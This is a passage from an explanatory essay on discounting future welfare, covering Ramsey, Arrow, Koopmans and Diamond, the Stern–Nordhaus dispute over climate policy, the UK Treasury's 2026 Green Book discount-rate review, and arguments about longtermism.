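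A high η has awkward consequences too. Dasgupta compares a person living on $360 a year with one living on $36,000. Cutting the poor person's consumption by 1 per cent is as bad as cutting the rich person's by half if η is 2, and by 93 per cent if η is 3. Someone who chooses such values so that the present generation need not save so much has a strong reason to favour large transfers from rich to poor today, though Dasgupta notes that the transfers' effect on incentives complicates the comparison.

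Arrow responded to the same problem by giving up equal weights. He cited estimates that put η at 1.5 or less. With equal weights, such values would require people to save at least two-thirds of their income, which he called an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". He concluded that ρ must be positive and very tentatively suggested about 1 per cent. But if η is 1.5 and capital earns 4 per cent, a ρ of 1 per cent only reduces saving from two-thirds of income to a half, which is still more than three times the share Britain was saving when Dasgupta wrote. Greaves discusses the 1999 version of Arrow's argument.

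These very large shares also depend on the assumption that capital earns the same return however much of it a nation builds up. In *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, Smith (2009) assumes, as is more usual, that each addition to capital yields less than the one before. The best saving share in the long run then cannot exceed capital's share of income, typically about 30 per cent. Smith also tried the Stern Review's values in a climate model by the economist William Nordhaus, and the best saving share never rose above 32 per cent, or above 26 per cent with η at 2.

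Arrow argued that a moral principle should give acceptable results under any physically possible technology, and Dasgupta defends artificial models because they help us see which assumption produces a given result. Both points are reasonable if we want to test a principle. But Smith's result makes it doubtful that equal weights would impoverish people in an economy like ours.

Discounting can also require sacrifices from people who live later. Ramsey calculated that if a nation discounts welfare at a rate above the return on capital, it will use up its wealth until people live at bare subsistence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar result that Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal published in 1974. In a simple economy that depends on exhaustible resources, consumption falls towards zero under the best plan if ρ is positive. Robert Solow found in the same year that consumption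 could grow indefinitely without discounting. Pigou had worried about such sacrifices when he wrote about coal.

### May we favour our children?

Someone can agree that all welfare is equally valuable and still deny that we must always produce as much of it as possible. Parents buy their children presents with money that would do more good for strangers, and most of us think this is permissible. Arrow applied the same reasoning to generations. He proposed that each generation may give its own welfare more weight than that of later generations, while weighting all later generations equally.

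No generation can carry out such a plan alone, because each decides only how much to leave to the next and has to guess what its successors will do. Arrow argued that the outcome looks roughly as if someone had discounted the future at a constant rate, although no generation does. This explains how a society might act as though ρ were positive, but it doesn't make later welfare worth any less.

In *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, Mogensen defends a gradual decline in concern for later generations (𝛿 is another symbol for the rate of pure time preference). Mogensen points out that a man can care more about his wife than about strangers without thinking that strangers have a lower moral status. In the same way, we may care most about the next generation because they are our children, less about our grandchildren, and less again about the people after them. The reason for caring less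 is the weaker family tie, which usually goes with a later date.

Parfit had objected that weakening ties cannot justify the constant discount rate that economists use, because we owe something even to strangers and should not give our remote descendants less. Mogensen accepts that the rate must fall towards zero. A constant 1.5 per cent would give people 500 years from now about 1/1,710 of our weight. Accepting that would mean valuing one of ourselves above 1,700 strangers alive today, which Mogensen thinks would take "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". He suggests that the weight should never drop below 1/500.

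Kinship also seems to give us no reason to discount the welfare of other people's descendants. Climate change will do most harm in poor countries, and the victims will be strangers to many people in rich countries, whether those victims live now or in 2150. Mogensen replies that in such cases humanity as a whole is deciding, and everyone born later will be humanity's descendant. He imagines two parents, strangers to each other, who can save two of three drowning people if they work together. The three are the first parent's son, the second parent's daughter, and a stranger to both parents. Neither parent has any special reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save their own two children.

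Even if we accept all this, it does little to limit the sacrifices Arrow feared. A constant discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year reduces the weight of welfare a thousand years from now to about one three-millionth. With a floor of 1/500, that welfare would count about 6,000 times as much, and the welfare of a large enough future population could still outweigh ours. Mogensen concludes that we should be open to the possibility that morality demands very great sacrifices.

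It is also unclear whether a government may share its citizens' partiality. Pigou's oak planter cares little about a remote heir, and Pigou saw this as a reason for the state to act. Dasgupta likewise thinks arguments from partiality belong to private decisions, and that public officials should keep their personal interests out of their judgements. Mogensen's argument works best if the state acts only for people now alive. If the state is also a trustee for the unborn, as Pigou held, it also acts for people who have no reason to favour our generation over their own.

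### Endless futures

Ramsey's nation lasts for ever, which makes it hard to add up welfare without discounting. One unit of welfare a year for ever comes to an infinite total, and so does two units a year, although two is plainly better. Ramsey avoided this problem by adding up the shortfalls from Bliss, but his method works only if the nation approaches Bliss fast enough for the shortfalls to have a finite total.

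Sometimes there is no best plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that it attributes to David Gale, in which a cake that never spoils has to feed infinitely many generations. Each further slice does a person less good than the one before, so making an unequal division more even always improves it. But the only equal division gives each generation nothing, which is the worst plan.

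Tjalling Koopmans (1960) and Peter Diamond (1965) proved that treating generations equally causes trouble even when welfare isn't added up. They considered rankings of endless streams of welfare that are sensitive and continuous. A ranking is sensitive if a stream always becomes better when one generation gains and none loses. It is continuous if very small changes in a stream never make it jump in the ranking. Koopmans showed that a ranking with both properties must show impatience, and that under two further conditions it must add up welfare at a positive discount rate. Diamond, who credited the proof to Menahem Yaari, showed that no such ranking can treat all generations equally, which would require a stream to stay just as good when generations trade places. Arrow quotes Koopmans as still having "an ethical preference for neutrality" between generations despite his own result.

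A small example shows the conflict. Suppose the first generation has 0 units of welfare in stream A and 100 in stream B, and the streams are otherwise identical, with later generations that include one at every whole number from 1 to 99. Because the ranking is sensitive, B is better. Now rearrange A so that the first generation gets 99, the generation that had 99 gets 98, and so on down to the generation that had 1, which gets 0. If all generations count equally, A is exactly as good as before, but every generation is now within 1 unit of its level in B.

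An endless stream can also include generations at every tenth of a unit, every thousandth, and so on. We can therefore bring A as close to B as we like without making A any better. Continuity then requires A and B to be equally good, although B is better.

We can avoid the contradiction by giving up the continuity assumption. In the rearranged stream, 100 generations each have 1 unit less than in B, so the total loss is still 100 units. Finer steps spread the same loss over more generations, so a person who counts all welfare equally has no reason to think the streams have become more alike. According to Greaves, Svensson proved in 1980 that without continuity, a complete ranking can treat generations equally and keep the other conditions.

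We can also accept a ranking that leaves some pairs of streams unranked. In 1965 Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed that one stream is at least as good as another if its running total is at least as high at every date from some point on. By this test, two units a year is better than one. But suppose one stream runs 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and another runs 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. The first is ahead after every odd year and the second after every even year, so the test ranks neither above the other. This may matter little in practice, since a government only has to compare the policies it faces.

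The risk of extinction may make humanity's expected future finite. Arrow asks us to imagine an investment that only the first generation can make and that brings a tiny benefit every year for ever. Without discounting, the total benefit is infinite and would justify almost any sacrifice. But if h, the annual risk of extinction, is always 0.1 per cent, humanity can expect to last about 1/h, or 1,000 years. Giving up one unit of welfare then makes sense only if it brings more than a thousandth of a unit a year. Pigou accepted discounting for extinction, which is consistent with giving equal weight to everyone who does live. The total could still be infinite if h fell towards zero quickly enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting for ever.

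Even if these theorems justify giving up equal treatment, they give little support for the rates economists use. Dasgupta points out that Koopmans's conditions allow a very low ρ, and Greaves adds that the theorems give no reason to object to a rate of 10^−100 per cent a year. At that rate, a benefit a million years from now would keep practically all its weight.

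## What the choice of rate changes in climate policy and longtermism

The dispute over discounting has mattered most in climate policy, because the costs of cutting emissions come early and many of the benefits come late. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) cites research finding that a burst of carbon dioxide still causes 80 per cent of its peak warming after a hundred years.

The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government by a team under the economist Nicholas Stern, found that unchecked climate change would do as much harm as losing at least 5 per cent of world output every year, now and for ever. It put the cost of preventing the worst of this at about 1 per cent of output a year. A technical annex quotes Pigou on the defective telescopic faculty, along with harsher remarks by Ramsey and Harrod, and concludes that a future generation, if it exists, has the same claim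 on us as our own. Pigou's remark alone would not support this conclusion, since it concerns how a person sees his own future satisfactions.

Stern's team therefore set ρ at zero and discounted welfare only for the risk of extinction, which they put at 0.1 per cent a year. They admitted that even this seemed high. It implies an almost 10 per cent chance of extinction within a century, and a species that had always faced that risk would probably not have lasted as long as ours has. They also set η at 1 and expected consumption per head to grow by about 1.3 per cent a year, so their consumption discount rate, r, was about 1.4 per cent.

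### Stern and Nordhaus

William Nordhaus replied in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007). In his own climate model he used a ρ of 1.5 per cent and an η of 2. With growth of about 2 per cent, that makes r about 5.5 per cent.

Welfare a century away keeps about 90 per cent of its weight when discounted at 0.1 per cent a year and about 22 per cent at 1.5 per cent. The gap is much wider for goods, because Nordhaus also differed from Stern about η and growth. The table starts from Stern's assumptions and moves them towards Nordhaus's.

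| Assumptions | r | Value today of £1,000 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stern's | 1.4% | £249 |
| Stern's, but discounting welfare at 1.5% | 2.8% | £63 |
| Stern's, but with η = 2 | 2.7% | £70 |
| Both changes | 4.1% | £18 |
| Both changes, and growth of 2% | 5.5% | £5 |

Raising η from 1 to 2 reduces the value of the damage almost as much as raising the rate on welfare to 1.5 per cent. Nordhaus found the same effect in his model. The best carbon tax for 2015 was $35 a ton of carbon on his own assumptions and about $360 on Stern's. When he kept Stern's 0.1 per cent rate on welfare but raised η to 3, the tax fell to $36. A planner who treats all generations almost equally can still favour a low carbon tax if she expects later people to be much richer and thinks the rich benefit little from extra consumption.

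Nordhaus also gave an example meant to show that Stern's assumptions are absurd. Suppose that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will reduce consumption by 0.1 per cent every year from 2200 onwards. On Stern's assumptions, the world should be willing to give up 56 per cent of a whole year's consumption now to remove it. The figure is large because an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year gives humanity about 1,000 more years on average. Losing a thousandth of consumption in each of 1,000 years adds up to a full year's consumption, which is then reduced to account for the risk of extinction before 2200.

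Most people would probably find that sacrifice excessive, but its size depends as much on η as on the low rate on welfare, because with η at 1 the loss matters just as much however rich people have become. If we keep Stern's 0.1 per cent and raise η to 2, the world should give up only about 0.4 per cent of a year's consumption. If we instead leave η at 1 and raise the rate on welfare to 1.5 per cent, the figure is about 0.3 per cent.

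But if warming made later generations poorer than we are, a higher η would strengthen the case for climate policy. In *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, Stern (2013) complained that many economists had made serious errors about discounting, partly because they paid too little attention to how large the damage could be.

### Should the rate follow the market?

Nordhaus chose ρ and η together so that his model would reproduce the returns investors actually earn. He objected to Stern's approach partly on political grounds, and described the planner in the Stern Review as perhaps "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire". His objection resembles Marglin's charge that Pigou was authoritarian.

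He also had an argument that doesn't depend on impatience. If ordinary investments earn 5.5 per cent, £1 invested today will grow to about £211 in a century, while £1 put into a climate project that returns 1.4 per cent will grow to about £4. People living then would rather have the £211, and a planner who cares about them as much as about us should want that too.

The economist Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit had answered this kind of argument in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). The higher return helps future people only if somebody makes the investment, leaves it alone for a century and passes the proceeds to the people the damage hurts. If we spend the money instead, we can't excuse the damage by saying that we could have compensated them. Some harms, such as an early death, may also be impossible to compensate. Nordhaus's argument is therefore a good reason to choose the most productive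 way of helping later generations, but it doesn't establish how much we should help them.

Using market returns to find the right value of ρ is harder to defend. Pigou thought that investors demand part of their 5 per cent because they undervalue next year. If he was right, a planner who relies on market returns will repeat their mistake. Millner and Heal add that even in perfect markets, prices may be a poor guide for a planner, because people's choices now may not match what they will want later, unborn people don't trade, and traders may hold false beliefs about the future. In real markets, polluters also don't pay for the harm they do. Today's prices reflect this, so a government can't infer from them what returns would be once it made polluters pay.

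But the alternative is also open to criticism. Millner and Heal point out that small changes in ρ or η can enormously change how much a distant benefit is worth today, and that no scientific finding can settle which ρ and η are right. Critics can fairly ask why a few economists' moral views should determine the choice.

### What economists recommend

Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje surveyed about 200 experts in *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The most common answer for ρ was zero, the rate Pigou and Ramsey favoured, but fewer than half of the experts gave it. The median was 0.5 per cent, and a minority who gave much higher figures raised the mean to 1.1 per cent.

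The experts agreed more about r. Their median was 2 per cent, which more than three-quarters of them found acceptable, and over 90 per cent would accept a rate somewhere between 1 and 3 per cent. Stern's 1.4 per cent falls in this range and Nordhaus's 5.5 per cent is far above it. The comparison is a little unfair to Nordhaus, because the survey asked about benefits that are certain to arrive, whereas he was matching his rate to the return on risky capital. In 2023 the same four researchers published a survey that included philosophers, and they gave the result in its title, *Philosophers and Economists Agree on Climate Policy Paths but for Different Reasons*.

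Many experts also want the rate to fall as the horizon lengthens. Greaves discusses an argument of the economist Martin Weitzman's for this, which starts from our uncertainty about the right rate. If that rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 5 per cent, a benefit of £1,000 in a century is worth either £370 or £8 today, and the average is £189. A constant rate of about 1.7 per cent would give the same result, which is well below the 3 per cent average of the two rates. Over 300 years the equivalent rate falls to about 1.2 per cent, because the benefit is worth almost nothing at 5 per cent and nearly all of the average comes from the 1 per cent case.

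### The Treasury's Green Book

British government departments must follow the Treasury's Green Book when they propose significant public spending. Before 2003 it based its discount rate on the return that money would earn in the private sector, much as Nordhaus recommends. The Treasury then switched to a rate calculated from ρ, η and growth, which stood at 3.5 per cent until 2026. In November of that year the University of York (2026) reported that the government had cut the rate to 3 per cent after a review by Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, two of the economists behind the expert survey. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

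Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, set out the old rate and their proposed 3 per cent as follows.

| Component | Old rate | Review's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| η × growth | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Risk of rare economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Adjustment after comparison with other evidence | none | +0.125% |
| Other risk | 1% | 1% |
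| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

The other evidence included inflation-protected government bonds, which were yielding about 2 per cent. The formula gives a similar rate before the last 1 per cent is added for risk, so the choice between ethics and markets makes much less difference for safe benefits than the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus suggests. The choice matters more for risky benefits. Freeman and Groom estimated that markets would add about 1.9 per cent for the risk of an average public project, but they could justify only 0.5 per cent with their own approach, and they settled on 1 per cent.

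The old 1 per cent for risk combined extinction, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete in unspecified proportions. The new 1 per cent is included because most public projects bring their largest benefits when the country is prosperous and needs them least. Extinction, which Pigou accepted as a reason to discount, no longer has a separate term. The possibility of severe but survivable disasters now reduces the rate, because people would be poorer after one and would value extra goods more.

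For the same reason, Freeman and Groom recommended a rate of only 1.5 per cent for projects whose benefits come mainly in a disaster, such as preparing for pandemics. They would reduce both rates for benefits more than 30 years away, and again after 75 years. On their figures, £1,000 of benefits a century from now is worth about £78 today for an ordinary project and £339 for one that helps mainly in a disaster. Under the old rules it was worth about £51.

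In the review, Freeman and Groom kept the rate of pure time preference, ρ, at 0.5 per cent, relying partly on expert opinion. They acknowledged that some accounts of welfare require a ρ of zero, but found little good evidence about what society prefers. At 0.5 per cent, welfare a century away counts for about 61 per cent as much as welfare today. CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* had recommended a ρ of zero.

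Pigou's distinction between wealth and satisfaction does appear in the rules for discounting health. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, published in February 2026, discounts health and life at 1.5 per cent, on the grounds that an extra year of life does people as much good when they are rich as when they are poor. Freeman and Groom preferred to value health in money, let that value rise as people grow richer, and discount it like everything else. They expected this to make little difference to the results.

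They did not trust any fixed schedule over very long periods, since small errors in the rate compound. For projects lasting more than 125 years, they recommended examining welfare effects directly. They also wanted the government to publish the undiscounted benefits of any project that affects several generations, so that people could discuss fairness between generations separately.

### Why longtermism needs a near-zero rate

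Longtermists consider effects over thousands or millions of years. Over such periods, even a ρ of 0.5 per cent would settle most questions in favour of the present, since it reduces the weight of welfare 1,000 years from now to less than 1 per cent of the weight of present welfare.

The effect is clearest in the value of making humanity safer. Permanently reducing the hazard rate, h, from 0.1 per cent to 0.01 per cent raises humanity's expected future, 1/h, from 1,000 years to 10,000. If every year contains the same welfare, the future becomes ten times as valuable.

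Pure time preference removes nearly all of this gain. The discounted total is 1/(ρ + h), so with ρ at 1 per cent it rises only from about 91 years' worth of welfare to 99. Even complete safety would bring it only to 100. A planner using this rate would still pay something to prevent extinction, mainly to protect people over the next century or two, but she would have little reason to care whether humanity lasts for a thousand years or a million.

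Cowen and Parfit attacked discounting by pointing out that, at a rate of 5 per cent, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. They also asked the reader to imagine learning at 21 that he will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. They argued that the usual reasons for discounting, such as risk and growing wealth, don't justify caring less about welfare just because it comes later.

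The philosopher Toby Ord takes a similar approach in an appendix to *The Precipice* (2020), a book on risks to humanity's future. He accepts discounting money because later people may be richer, but he rejects pure time preference, so his only reason to discount welfare is the risk of catastrophe. Because we don't know how large that risk is, he argues, the distant future deserves more weight than an average estimate of the risk would suggest. If h is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, the expected future is 5,050 years, the average of 100 and 10,000. Using the average hazard of 0.505 per cent would give only 198 years. This is Weitzman's argument about uncertain rates applied to extinction.

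Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a more ambitious conclusion in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019, revised 2021). They argue that in the most important decisions we face today, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future. For example, they estimate that spending another $1.2 billion on searching for large asteroids would reduce the risk of extinction over the next century by about 1 in 300 billion. Their main estimate of the number of future lives is 10^24, a trillion trillion, so each $100 would save about 300,000 lives on average, while it takes the best malaria charities several thousand dollars to save one.

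This comparison depends on ρ being almost zero. If ρ is 1 per cent and 100 million people are born every year for as long as humanity lasts, all their lives together count for at most 10 billion lives today, and $100 spent searching for asteroids would save about three-billionths of a life. The comparison also depends on the number of future lives. With 10^18 instead of 10^24, $100 would save about 0.3 of a life, which is still better than the malaria charities but no longer by an enormous margin.

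### Can we affect the far future?

If we reject pure time preference, a benefit in a million years matters as much as the same benefit today. But it doesn't follow that anything we do now will bring such a benefit about. Christian Tarsney examines this problem in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). He imagines an action that moves the world into a better state, which lasts until some event cancels the difference. Such an event may happen in any year. A disaster might destroy what we protected, or later people might have made the same improvement without us.

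The chance of such an event works like a discount rate. If it is 1 per cent a year, the expected effect of our action falls to about 0.004 per cent of its initial size after a thousand years, even though welfare counts equally at every date. A longtermist who concludes that ρ should be zero can thus get the same numbers as an economist who discounts at 1 per cent.

Longtermism does well in Tarsney's models if we aim only to maximize expected value and don't mind relying on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, such as those from settling other star systems. On some plausible views about the world, though, most of the expected value comes from those tiny probabilities. Someone who thinks it unreasonable to stake so much on them could reject strong longtermism without discounting anyone's welfare.

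David Thorstad raises a different difficulty in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). In the earlier example, the expected future grew by 9,000 years because the hazard fell permanently, but most of what we can do is likely to reduce it only temporarily. Suppose h is 0.1 per cent and we remove all risk for the next hundred years, after which it returns. The expected future grows from 1,000 years to 1,100. If h is 1 per cent, it grows from 100 years to 200. The gain is a hundred years in both cases, so believing that humanity is in great danger doesn't make a century of safety more valuable.

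The gain becomes enormous only if the danger is high now and will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis and doubts the arguments for it. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, at about one in six over the next century. If that risk continued, humanity could expect to last about 550 years, compared with about a million years if only the risk from natural causes remained, which he puts at about 1 in 10,000 per century.

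A longtermist doesn't have to be sure that the danger will pass. If there is a 10 per cent chance that only the natural risk will remain after this century, removing Ord's one-in-six risk now would add about 17,000 years to the expected length of the future. But the argument depends on that 10 per cent, and we have little evidence for choosing it over 1 per cent or one in a million.

Pigou's proposals did not depend on such estimates. He asked the state to protect the future "in some degree", and his main examples were coal, fish and forests, where a government can see what people are wasting and who is likely to need it. Someone could share his objection to discounting and support protecting fishing grounds, but still doubt that anyone alive today can predictably improve the world 10,000 years from now.
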